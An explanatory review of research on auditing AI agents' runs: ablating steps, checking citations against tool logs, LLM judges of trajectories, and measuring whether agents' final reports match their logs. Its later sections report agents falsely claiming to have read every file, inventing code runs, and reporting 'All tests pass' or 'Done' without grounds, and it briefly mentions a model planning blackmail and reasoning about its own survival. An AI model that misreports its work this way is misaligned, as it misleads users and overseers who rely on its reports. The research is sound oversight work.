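If the report stays the same after an edit, the agent may have ignored the step, but another explanation is often more likely.

Deleting a document may change nothing because the agent already has the same information from somewhere else. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) deleted single documents from a search agent's results more than 23,000 times, rerunning the rest of the search each time. The typical deletion did not change the answer, the quality of the next query or the number of searches. In their example, the agent has to find the party of Hawaii's sixth governor, Linda Lingle. It reads early on that she was the first Republican governor since 1962. If a later search returns another page about her party, deleting that page changes nothing, even though the page is good evidence.

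The same question shows how a document can matter without containing the answer. One passage says only that Lingle was the sixth governor, but without it the agent wouldn't know whose party to look up.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues classify about 36 percent of the documents as influential in this indirect way. That share is probably too high, because they didn't compare their results with unedited reruns or harmless edits. Deleting a document made the final answer slightly better on average, so many of the individual changes may have been due to chance.

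Written reasoning also contains a lot of redundancy. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) removed single steps from models' solutions to maths problems and found that at most 8.9 percent of steps were critical. Removing steps one at a time doesn't show that a model could do without all the other steps at once. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), removing certain components of a neural network one at a time reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 percent each, but removing them together reduced it by 43.8 percent, because each had been compensating for the others.

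An edit can also miss the part of the reasoning that matters. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied two small Qwen models that had to move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. When the researchers edited only the sentences about whether a file was locked, the model's next move changed in just one case. When they replaced all the reasoning with reasoning written for an unlocked file, the models moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases and 41 of 104. With their own reasoning, they never did. The move apparently followed the plan at the end of the reasoning, which the smaller edit had left intact. (When the lock had changed partway through the task, the full swap still redirected one of the models but had little effect on the other.)

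The model may also write the deleted step again. Macar and colleagues found that models often restated an important idea a few sentences after its removal, so they regenerated the text until the idea no longer reappeared and then measured the effect. Sentences in which a model planned the blackmail were hard to remove and had a large effect once gone, while sentences about the model's own survival were easy to remove and made almost no difference. An agent can similarly repeat its call to a tool whose output the developer deleted, and the second call is easy to spot in the log.

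The best way to tell redundancy from neglect is to remove overlapping steps together. In the effusion example, both the segmentation program and the image model place the fluid on the right. Suppose that the agent can't see the scan, and that repeated runs give these invented results:

| Segmentation output | Image model's output | Reports with "right" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 100 |
| removed | kept | 100 |
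| kept | removed | 100 |
| removed | removed | 10 |

Removing either output alone has no effect, so a developer who tested one step at a time would conclude that "right" depended on neither. Removing both shows that it depended on having at least one of them.

Shah uses *Shapley values*, a method from game theory, to divide the credit in such cases. The method adds the steps in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the outcome. If the segmentation output comes first, it raises the rate from 10 to 100 percent. If it comes second, it adds nothing. Its share is

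½ × (100 − 10) + ½ × (100 − 100) = 45 points

The image model's share is also 45 points, and the two shares add up to the full 90-point difference. Shah has tested the method only on small artificial systems with known causes, where it recovered the right split for two steps that jointly caused a failure. With many steps, the number of combinations grows too quickly to test them all, so a developer would sample some combinations or test only the steps that contain the same information.

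## Checking each claim in the answer against the steps cited for it

Editing a step and rerunning the agent ten or more times is too slow and expensive to do for every sentence of every report. A cheaper approach is to compare each claim in the finished report with the steps the agent cites for it. Most of this work needs only the log.

### Five checks on the word "right"

Suppose the agent in the effusion example cites a logged step for each part of its finding, and cites the segmentation call for "right". A doctor or a program can check that citation in this order:

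1. The cited call exists. The harness log has a segmentation call with that identifier.
2. Its arguments fit the question. The agent ran the program on this patient's current scan and asked it to outline pleural fluid.
3. Its output contains what the agent attributes to it. The logged region is on the right and measures 120 millilitres.
4. The claim follows from the output. A region that lies entirely on the right is good evidence for "right".
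5. Removing the output weakens the answer. Without the region, the agent writes "right" less often, or the remaining evidence no longer justifies the word.

A citation can pass the earlier checks and still fail a later one. If the agent ran the program on last year's scan, the log contains a real call and the report may quote its output correctly, but the output describes the wrong scan. If the agent cites the classifier as evidence that the fluid is on the right, the call, its arguments and the quoted 0.86 are all correct, but the probability that fluid is present doesn't show which side it is on.

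The removal check is the only one that may need a rerun, and its result is the hardest to interpret because the image model's output also supports "right". The first four checks would not catch the mirrored scan described earlier.

### Agents that cite their own tool calls

An ordinary agent doesn't state which output each sentence rests on. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained an agent to do so while it writes. The agent answers questions about images with seven tools, including a text reader, a calculator and a web search. It attaches at least one record to each sentence of its answer:

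(ℓ, *z*, *r*)

Here ℓ identifies the tool call, *z* is the piece of output that the sentence relies on, and *r* is one of three relations. A *quotation* repeats the output almost word for word. A *compression* shortens it without adding anything. An *inference* derives something new from it, such as an age from two dates. About two thirds of the records in the training and test data are quotations.

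A record passes if the call exists, the quoted evidence really comes from that call, and the stated relation holds between the evidence and the sentence. Each test gives 1 or 0, and the researchers multiply the results:

*v* = *v*(call) × *v*(source) × *v*(relation)

These tests match three of the five checks above. None of them covers whether the call's arguments fit the question, so an accurate quotation from a search about the wrong company could pass.

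Yu and colleagues filtered their training data by testing the effect of removing cited evidence. A language model given the correct answer wrote a response and records for each of 23,655 existing trajectories. The researchers then deleted or masked each cited piece of evidence and had a model evaluate the answer and its records again. If the evaluation didn't change, they discarded the example. After this and their other filters, 14,183 examples remained.

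This filter also discards good citations whenever a second output supports the same sentence, as with "right" in the effusion example. Because a separate model did the re-evaluation, the filter tests which outputs that model depends on, and the trained agent may depend on different ones.

After training on these examples, the agent went through reinforcement learning with the reward

*R* = *R*(answer) × *R*(trace) × (1 + 0.5 *R*(cite))

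*R*(answer) is 1 for a correct answer. *R*(trace) is 1 only if every record passes, so a single invented citation reduces the whole reward to zero. *R*(cite) is the share of tool calls that the answer validly cites. If a correct answer cites all three of the agent's tool calls, the reward is 1.5. A fourth, uncited call would lower the reward to 1.375.

That discourages pointless calls, but it could also discourage second opinions. If the fourth call went to a tool that found no fluid, the agent couldn't cite the result in support of an effusion and would lose reward for having checked.

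The table compares three versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model on 2,550 test questions.

| Training | Correct answers (%) | Traceable answers (%) | Citation F1 (%) | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use only | 70.9 | – | – | 4,949 |
| Tool use with citations | 73.6 | 77.5 | 70.7 | 4,034 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 78.2 | 93.6 | 90.5 | 3,486 |

An answer counts as traceable if Gemini 2.5 Pro judges that all its records pass. Citation F1 measures agreement with the reference records, which a language model wrote. Both figures therefore depend on models' judgement, and neither measures the share of answers that are correct.

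Yu and colleagues' model was 7.3 points more accurate than the same model trained only to use tools. This is a fairer comparison than the 23.8-point lead they emphasise over Gemini 2.5 Pro with tools, because Gemini hadn't been trained on this dataset. Removing either the traceability requirement or the citation bonus lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so the citation rewards probably account for part of the 7.3-point lead.

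In one published example, an agent was asked when a manufacturer shown in a photograph first entered motorcycle racing. The agent described the image, read the text in it and searched the web. Its answer cites the description for the manufacturer and the search for the date, but never cites the text reader. The researchers conclude that reading the text was redundant. The missing citation is weak evidence for that, since the text could have influenced the search without supporting any sentence in the answer. The final version of the agent skipped this step and still got the date right, which is better evidence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that valid records don't prove that the model used the evidence internally.

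### How often research agents' citations hold up

Commercial and open-source research agents already cite web pages in their reports. Many of them divide the work among several agents. One summarises web pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes or assembles the report. A citation can be lost at each handover.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, measured this in three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks. They took a sample of sentences from each agent and used a language model to look for support in the material that the agent had received. They sorted the errors into four types:

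- hallucination, where the input doesn't fully support the sentence
- reliance on uncited input, where the support comes from a passage without a source
- uncited output, where the sentence has good sources but cites none
- insufficient citations, where the sentence cites only some of the sources it needs

In AI-Q, 69.1 percent of the orchestrator's sentences were free of these errors. In MS-Agent, the figure was 83.2 percent for the orchestrator but only 38.4 percent for the agent that drafts the chapters. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, it was 7.5 percent. Agents that summarised one document at a time did better, with 85.1 to 99.1 percent of their sentences free of errors.

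These percentages cover only errors that each agent introduced. A sentence can match the notes and still be wrong because the notes misreport the web page. The measurements are also approximate, since the automated labels matched human ones on 76 percent of 50 sentences.

About 85 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31 percent of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest involved citations. So in many cases the run contained the evidence, but the reader had no link to it. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it excerpts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes. These changes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by 5 percentage points.

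Other benchmarks report different rates because they count different things. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which the cited page supported the claim for 78 percent of OpenAI Deep Research's citations and 94 percent of those from Claude with search. On a 2026 benchmark with tasks from real users, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. A measure that looks only at existing citations misses sentences that should have one but don't. The same paper notes that such benchmarks don't check whether the cited web address exists, although this is the easiest check to make.

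### Correct answers from invalid queries

When the tool is a database, the arguments of a call are a program, so another program can check them. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, give the example of an analyst who asks which region had the highest average revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts. An agent might fail to exclude the trial accounts and still name the right region, if the mistake doesn't change the ranking. The same query could give a wrong answer next quarter.

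They consider a trace to have *integrity* if it has seven properties:

- explicit: it records the filters, groupings and other choices behind the answer
- executable: it contains a query or program that runs
- schema-valid: the tables and columns it refers to exist
- operator-faithful: its operations match the request, for example an average where the user asked for one
- replayable: running it again on the same data gives the same result
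- answer-consistent: the reported answer follows from that result
- auditable: someone else can inspect the computation and its assumptions

To make these properties easier to check, the agent first writes an *execution contract*. For the revenue question, the contract lists the customer and revenue tables, the column that joins them, the filters for active and non-trial customers, the grouping by region, and the formula for revenue per customer. A validator can then detect that the query lacks the trial filter, even if nobody knows the right answer. If the agent misunderstood the question when it wrote the contract, the validator won't catch the mistake.

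Dutta and Moharir also define the rate of correct answers with invalid traces:

CAIT = (correct answers with an invalid trace) / (all correct answers)

They measured it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions, using three prompts.

| Prompt | Correct answers | Of these, invalid trace | CAIT (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the query | 20 | 11 | 55.0 | 31.5–76.9 |
| Summarise the operations, then write it | 22 | 13 | 59.1 | 36.4–79.3 |
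| Write a contract, then the query | 24 | 11 | 45.8 | 25.6–67.2 |

The intervals are far too wide to show that contracts help. A bigger problem is that queries that passed the integrity check were no more likely to be right than those that failed it. The check compares the structure of each query with a reference query. Across the three prompts, 249 of the 300 queries ran. Of these, 122 passed the check, and 31 of them gave the right answer (25 percent). The other 127 failed it, and 35 of them gave the right answer (28 percent).

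Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that their checker can penalise valid rewrites, so some of the failing queries were probably valid. Some of the passing ones probably contained mistakes that it doesn't detect. CAIT is useful, but these values don't show that half of the model's correct answers were lucky.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, made a more careful count for a different kind of work, solving hard physics problems. They had physicists and language models look for the first false step in 237 solutions, then settled the disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16 percent) contained a genuine error.

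### Did the agent compute the value, see it and answer with it?

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) avoided the need for a judge by using PHREEQC, which simulates chemical reactions in water and always gives the same output for the same input. The researchers gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions about the simulator's results, after running it themselves to confirm each answer. They then reran all 11,007 simulator calls from 5,773 agent runs.

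For the 137 questions with numerical answers, they asked three things about each run:

- Did any of the agent's simulations print the right value? (probability *p*)
- If so, did that value appear in something the agent read? (*s*)
- If so, did the agent answer with it? (*c*)

Accuracy is then

*p* × *s* × *c* + *u*

where *u* is the share of questions that the agent got right without having seen the right value.

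The researchers compared two ways of delivering the simulator's report. The harness either pasted the text into the prompt or saved it as a file and gave the agent a table of contents.

| Model | Report | Computed the value (%) | Saw it, if computed (%) | Answered with it, if seen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | pasted | 52.6 | 98.6 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | file | 54.5 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | pasted | 65.0 | 96.6 | 95.3 |
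| GPT-5.2 | file | 62.5 | 90.7 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | pasted | 73.7 | 96.0 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | file | 80.0 | 91.2 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | file | 86.9 | 98.9 | 98.0 |

With files, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 computed the right value about as often as before, but they were less likely to see it and to answer with it. For example, one GPT-5.1 run had to find the pH after a reaction, and the options included 2.750 and 2.751. The simulator's report gave 2.751, but the agent never opened it. Instead, it read a second file it had asked the simulator to write, which gave 2.75065. It cut off the last digits and answered 2.750.

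A reader who compared that answer with the cited file would have caught the error, because 2.75065 rounds to 2.751. But in other runs the agent's own file contained a different quantity, and the right value was only in the unopened report. To catch that kind of error, the reader would have to check whether the cited output answers the question.

The GPT models did not open the report in 42 to 60 percent of their runs with files. Files reduced accuracy by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 points for GPT-5.2, but only the GPT-5.1 drop was statistically significant. The researchers therefore stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation and continued the same run with and without the file. Accuracy was 9.4 points lower with the file (95 percent interval 4.6 to 14.5), so the way the report was delivered caused the drop.

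Telling the models to round correctly didn't help, but telling them to take the value from the simulator's report did. All three GPT models then answered correctly about 99 percent of the time once they had seen the right value, and GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from about 73 to 82 percent. Switching from pasted text to files had barely changed GPT-5.4's overall score because it computed the right value more often but then used it correctly less often.

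The rates also imply that GPT-5.1 with files answered at least 9 percent of the numerical questions correctly without having seen the right value.

This audit is unusually objective, but it needs a repeatable tool and a known answer. A hospital could run it on test scans with known measurements, though not on a new patient, to find out whether its agent tends to get correct results from the tool but fail to carry them into the report.

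### Judges that read the whole run

Most agent runs have no known right value to search for, so researchers often give the log to a language model and ask it to find mistakes. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, describe a method called TRACE (unrelated to TRACER) that needs no reference solution. It stores each action, its input and its output in an "evidence bank". A judge then scores three things:

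- *Hallucination* is the share of the agent's thoughts that don't follow from the evidence collected so far.
- *Efficiency* is the number of outputs needed to reach the answer, divided by the number collected.
- *Adaptivity* is whether the agent tries a sensible alternative after a tool fails.

If the judge decided that two of the three outputs in the effusion example were enough, the run's efficiency would be 2/3. So this measure, like TRACER's citation bonus, can count a useful second opinion as waste. The hallucination score also includes any fact the model supplies from its own knowledge, even a true one.

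The researchers tested TRACE on runs with planted flaws. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 94.6 percent of steps correctly for efficiency and 95.2 percent for hallucination when it used the evidence bank, compared with 86.1 and 89.7 percent when it only read the run. These percentages include correct verdicts on clean steps, so they don't measure the share of flaws it found.

Real mistakes are much harder to find. The 2025 TRAIL benchmark contains 148 runs in which people marked 841 errors. A judge must identify both the location and the type of each error. The best model that year, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 11 percent overall. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) lists its scores as 18.3 percent on runs in which the agent answered research questions and 5.0 percent on longer runs in which it fixed software.

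*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, October 2026) reported scores of 44 and 10 percent for its system, Sauron, using GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model scored 22 and 4 percent when it read each run in one pass. Scores from reading a whole log at once have therefore improved very little since 2025, despite much stronger models.

Sauron looks up small parts of the log and writes claims based on what it finds, each with a pointer to its source. A program checks exact values against that source. For claims that need interpretation, a separate model receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's earlier reasoning can't affect the check.

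Madvil and colleagues report higher figures, 61.6 and 63.8 percent, for a system that judges each step separately. These aren't comparable with Sauron's, because Madvil and colleagues count the share of *reported* errors that match an annotation, while Sanayei and colleagues count the share of *annotated* errors that the judge finds. If people marked ten errors and a judge reported only two of them and nothing else, it would score 100 percent by the first definition and 20 percent by the second. Both papers attribute their definition to TRAIL, so it is unclear which one the 2025 scores follow. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which makes evaluation software.

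Sanayei and colleagues also planted faults in the runs of a personal assistant. Sauron flagged 97 percent of the faulty runs and 2 percent of matching clean ones. A judge that received only the agent's final response did worse than chance, flagging 51 percent of the faulty runs and 68 percent of the clean ones. When given the full log, the same judge flagged 84 percent of the faulty runs and 13 percent of the clean ones.

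Checking the claims mattered less than having the log. In a separate test, removing the log lowered Sauron's F1 from 0.96 to 0.81, while removing claim checking lowered it only to 0.93 and made Sauron 40 percent cheaper.

Organising the log also helped in *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Models given the raw logs of programming agents located the faulty steps with F1 scores of 16 to 19 percent. When software first arranged the steps into a tree, separating those that changed something from those that only gathered information, the scores rose to between 46 and 48 percent. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), seven models found the critical mistake in only 40 to 44 percent of runs on average, even though an answer up to three steps too early counted as correct.

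Giving a judge the right answer can make it look better at checking reasoning than it is. When Yeadon and colleagues gave eight models the verified answer to each physics problem, the share of wrong-answer solutions in which the models detected errors rose by 30 percentage points. Detection did not improve for flawed solutions that reached correct answers, though there were only 24 of these, so the test could have missed a small improvement. The researchers then presented a solution's own wrong answer as the verified one, and the share of flawed solutions that the models flagged fell by 66 points. A judge with the reference answer may therefore mostly be comparing final answers, which can't reveal an invalid trace that reaches a correct one.

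### Choosing among the checks

| Check | Cost | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the cited call and compare the quoted output | Almost nothing | Invented calls, altered numbers | Real outputs that don't bear on the claim |
| Compare the call's arguments with a contract | One extra record per request | Missing filters, wrong tables | A contract that misreads the question |
| Judge whether the claim follows from the output | One model call or some expert time per claim | Citations that don't support the claim | Faulty tools, contrary evidence elsewhere |
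| Remove the cited output and rerun | Several agent runs per step | Answers that ignore the output | Dependence on evidence that another output duplicates |
| Trace a known value through the run | One rerun per tool call | The stage at which a right result got lost | Anything without a known answer |
| Have a model investigate the whole run | About $3 to $6 per run on TRAIL with GPT-5.6 Sol | Ignored failures, wasted calls, errors in uncited steps | More than half of the annotated errors |

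A hospital could run the lookup on every sentence, since a program can do it in a fraction of a second. Model judgements are also practical for routine use, but an expert should check a sample of them. Reruns make more sense when the hospital is choosing or updating an agent than for each patient's report.

All the checks on individual citations can miss contrary evidence, because the agent chooses what to cite. If a fourth tool had found no fluid, the agent could leave out that result, and every citation in the report would still pass. Wang and colleagues studied failed multi-agent runs and found that such contrary evidence was usually already in the log. The harness could reduce this problem by listing every output about a finding next to the sentence that reports it, including outputs the agent didn't cite.

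A simple search can also find failures that careful readers miss. Wang and colleagues scanned the logs of 58 failed runs by one multi-agent system. In 26 of those runs, a content filter had stopped the main agent, and the harness had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labelled these runs mostly blamed a different agent.

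## Whether the final report matches the log

An agent's report often describes the agent's own work as well as the patient, the code or the documents. The agent in the effusion example might end its report with "No change since last year's scan", and a doctor would assume that it had compared the two scans. If the log contains no call that opened last year's scan, the sentence is an *overclaim*, a claim to have done work that the log shows the agent did not do. The fluid may be unchanged, but the agent had no way of knowing that.

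Most users read the final report, not the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites interviews in which developers said they oversaw agents mainly through spot checks. Other agents that continue the task may also rely on the report.

### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents overclaim. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent reviews a folder of files and writes a short brief:

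- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of the code that configures a company's servers (100 files)
- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- a check of mathematical proofs before sign-off (240 files)
- a work plan based on a software team's backlog (519 files)

All five folders fit in the context windows of the eight proprietary models, so those agents had room to read everything. The prompts did not pressure the agents to claim success, and asked them to state how they had scoped the review. Each folder contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off.

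A program applied a lenient rule to the log to decide which files had been *touched*. A file counted if a tool result, from the agent or a subagent, contained at least one line unique to that file, so a keyword search that returned one such line was enough. If any file was untouched, a language model received the agent's report and the list of untouched files, and judged whether the report claimed a full review, did not mention the gap, or admitted it.

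Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The agent left at least one file untouched in 67.9 percent of them. In 52.8 percent of those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5 percent it didn't mention the gap. The researchers call both kinds misleading, and together they make up 80.4 percent of the incomplete reviews and more than half of all runs.

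In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs, reported that it had read all of them in full, and missed all three planted errors.

| Model | Runs with untouched files (%) | Of those, claimed a full review (%) | Of those, misleading in either way (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 56.4 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 57.6 | 94.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 34.1 | 90.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 62.7 | 85.1 |
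| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 55.0 | 85.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 64.0 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 73.7 | 82.5 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 9.8 | 75.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 73.6 | 75.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 58.3 | 66.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 51.7 | 65.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59.0 | 59.0 |

Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim of full coverage, but it usually didn't mention what it had left unread. A report with this kind of omission can still be literally true. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them. Claude Opus 5 always either claimed a full review or admitted that its review was incomplete. In one proof review, it listed how many proofs it had read in each folder and called the 113 unread ones in the largest folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

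The lenient rule probably makes the agents look more honest than they were. GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 proofs and wrote that it had read them all, but only 57 percent of the lines had appeared in its tool results. The benchmark counts this as a complete review. But Smyth and colleagues chose large, nested folders because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates apply to long, tedious reviews and shouldn't be extended to every task. When the judge repeated each verdict eight times, all eight agreed in 91.1 percent of the incomplete runs, which shows that the judge is consistent but not that people would agree with it.

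The agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 percent of the planted defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that touched every file. The agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most, 76.8 percent. They were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hardest to find, so differences between tasks explain some of the variation in these rates. Agents missed defects mainly because they hadn't read them. They reported 83.2 percent of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines, and 1.8 percent when they hadn't. A false claim of full coverage causes harm after the review, because it gives the user no reason to check the unread files.

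### Delegating to subagents

Splitting a long review among subagents should help, because each one has fewer files to read. Smyth and colleagues tested this in 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half and forbidding them in the other half.

With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9 to 97.3 percent, and the share of defects reported rose from 49.9 to 69.6 percent. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent, and the researchers conclude that subagents do not improve honesty.

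That conclusion is fair for the incomplete reviews, but the two groups aren't quite comparable because the reviews that stayed incomplete may have had smaller gaps. The share of all reviews that were misleading is more useful for a user deciding whether to allow subagents. It fell from 46 percent (276 of 600) to about 31 percent (183 of 600) because more reviews were complete.

### Tool calls that never happened

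An agent can also report using a tool that it never called. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave three OpenAI models from 2025 20 research questions and wrote a checklist of expected steps for each question. A language model then read the full log and marked each step as done or not done. The *compliance score* is the share of steps done, with more weight on the important ones.

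One question required the agent to identify a particular Formula 1 race and add up the points scored by drivers over 28. o3-mini skipped the race calendar, picked the wrong race, and then wrote as if it had run code to add up the points. The researchers describe this as typical of the model. GPT-4.1 got the right answer but added the points without running code. GPT-4.1-mini followed almost every step but got the wrong answer. On the five questions the researchers wrote themselves, average compliance scores were 39.7 for o3-mini, 79.8 for GPT-4.1 and 79.6 for GPT-4.1-mini.

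The score doesn't separate skipped steps from false reports. An agent fails the same checklist item whether it does the sum itself instead of running code or falsely claims to have run code, but only the false claim misleads the reader. The study is also small, and newer models may behave differently.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found that most of the fabricated tool use in its experiments arose because the harness accepted a tool request and a final answer in the same response, so the model could write its answer before any tool had run. According to the paper, stopping the model after each request, or rejecting an answer that follows an unexecuted request, would prevent much of the fabrication.

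### False reports in ordinary use

Benchmarks can't show how often agents misreport their work in everyday use. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to a coding agent. In 22.58 percent of those episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by saying that an upload had succeeded when it hadn't. The count leaves out false reports that the developer didn't notice.

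Problems of all kinds became rarer between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. The increase in share wasn't statistically significant within either code editors or command-line tools. It may partly reflect a shift towards command-line agents, where misreporting is a larger share of the problems.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected complaints about agents from eight Reddit communities. In 679 (10.3 percent) of the 6,623 reported failures, the agent misrepresented what it had done. In one case, a user discovered that the agent had not updated one of the 15 files it was supposed to change, although it had reported otherwise. The share of reports about each kind of failure reflects what people choose to post about, and it didn't correlate with how many of the 73 experienced users in a follow-up survey had met that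 kind of failure. These users rated misreported actions as relatively serious and hard to notice.

### What short reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' closing reports with the logs of real coding sessions. They define omission as the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to) / (all logged actions)

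Across 5,115 sessions, the final report left out an average of 90.6% of the logged actions, mentioning only about one in eleven. A language model that read only the report could reconstruct little of the log, with an F1 score of 0.20 for the types of action.

The omission rates are high mostly because the reports are short, and a good summary has to leave things out. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims, each of which could match at most one action. Even if all four claims were accurate, omission would be at least 1 − 4/59, or 0.93.

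The more serious problem is that the reports include claims the log doesn't support. About a third of the claims were about an outcome, such as a fixed bug, and the log often contained no action that would establish it. In one report, the agent wrote "All tests pass", but it had only run text searches through the test files, not the tests themselves.

When an agent departed from its original plan, its report also tended to resemble the plan more than what the agent did (a correlation of 0.55). For example, if an agent plans to edit a file and test it but skips the test, its report may still mention a test. The comparison is crude because it sorts actions into only six broad types. Both measures also use the same log, so part of the correlation may come from that overlap.

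### Real actions, broader claims

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked individual claims in coding agents' work reports against the records. They call a claim unfaithful if it contradicts the records or goes beyond what the records establish. Of 435 reports, 37.24 percent contained at least one such claim.

The researchers also studied 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3 percent, the agent overstated what its work had achieved. Only 3.8 percent were wrong about whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. These proportions may differ for claims that no user questioned.

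In one case, a user wanted an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request was unchanged. The agent had taken every action it reported, so a program that checked the log only for a merge, a test run and a push would have accepted the report.

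Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out a false claim. The agent's recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes, with a median of 5.6.

The three studies of coding sessions all draw on SWE-chat, a public collection in which most sessions use Anthropic's Claude Code, so they shouldn't count as three independent confirmations.

Errors seem to occur mostly in reports that claim the work is finished. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then compared their final reports with the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which had claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. A user can therefore trust an agent's admission that work is unfinished more than its claim to have finished.

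### What a log adds over a single-pass model

The agents in OverclaimBench misled their users even though a complete log existed. Keeping a log evidently doesn't stop false reports, but it makes many of them easy to catch. The harness writes the log, so a program can list the files that never appeared in a tool result and compare that list with the report without analyzing the proofs or the code.

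A single-pass model could receive all 240 proofs in its prompt and write "I checked every proof line by line". The prompt would show that the model had the proofs, but no record would show which ones it had examined. To test the claim, a user would have to check the proofs independently and see whether the model had missed any errors.

Like a single-pass model, an agent that opens a file can overstate how carefully it checked the contents. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof to approve. When it approved the proof, it often restated the faulty step in its correct form, and it reported having checked the argument line by line. The log confirms that the model received the file, but not how carefully the model checked it. Readers can therefore use a log to check an agent's claims about what it fetched and ran, but they are little better able to check claims about its judgement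 than they would be with a single-pass model.

### Showing the evidence in the report

Yang and colleagues propose that a report should show the record behind each important claim and state what remains unchecked. In one case, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors, kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. If the report had quoted that line, the developer could have seen that it showed only that the check had finished, not that it had found no errors. The researchers haven't tested whether quoting the log changes what readers accept. The next section describes readers who accept false entries in the log itself.

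*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that turns a coding agent's session into a graph, so that a reviewer can click from a claim to the actions, files and checks behind it. Ordinary software extracts the records, but a language model groups and links them, so a link may be wrong even when the records are right. The paper demonstrates the tool on two sessions and doesn't measure whether it helped reviewers find more errors.

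The harness can also sign a receipt for each tool call. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the receipt contains hashes of the input and output, and the harness signs it with a key that the model doesn't have. A program can then immediately reject any claim that cites a nonexistent receipt. This check would catch o3-mini's invented code run if the report had to cite a receipt for it, but it would miss the agent's push to the wrong repository, because that push would have a valid receipt.

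### Checking the report before delivery

Catching a stretched claim requires checking what the claim means. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the earlier log and a guide to common kinds of false claim. They used 2,356 human-labelled claims to compare FaithDetector with the same model when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

| Method | Unfaithful claims found (%) | Alarms that were correct (%) |
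|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 59.7 | 78.8 |
| FaithDetector | 87.0 | 90.9 |

The published rates imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed roughly 60 of them and raised about 40 false alarms. In one, it rejected a claim that installing a package had created a file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The researchers caution that their labels may share errors with the detector. They tested it on finished sessions, so it isn't known whether agents would write better reports if they received its objections before delivery.

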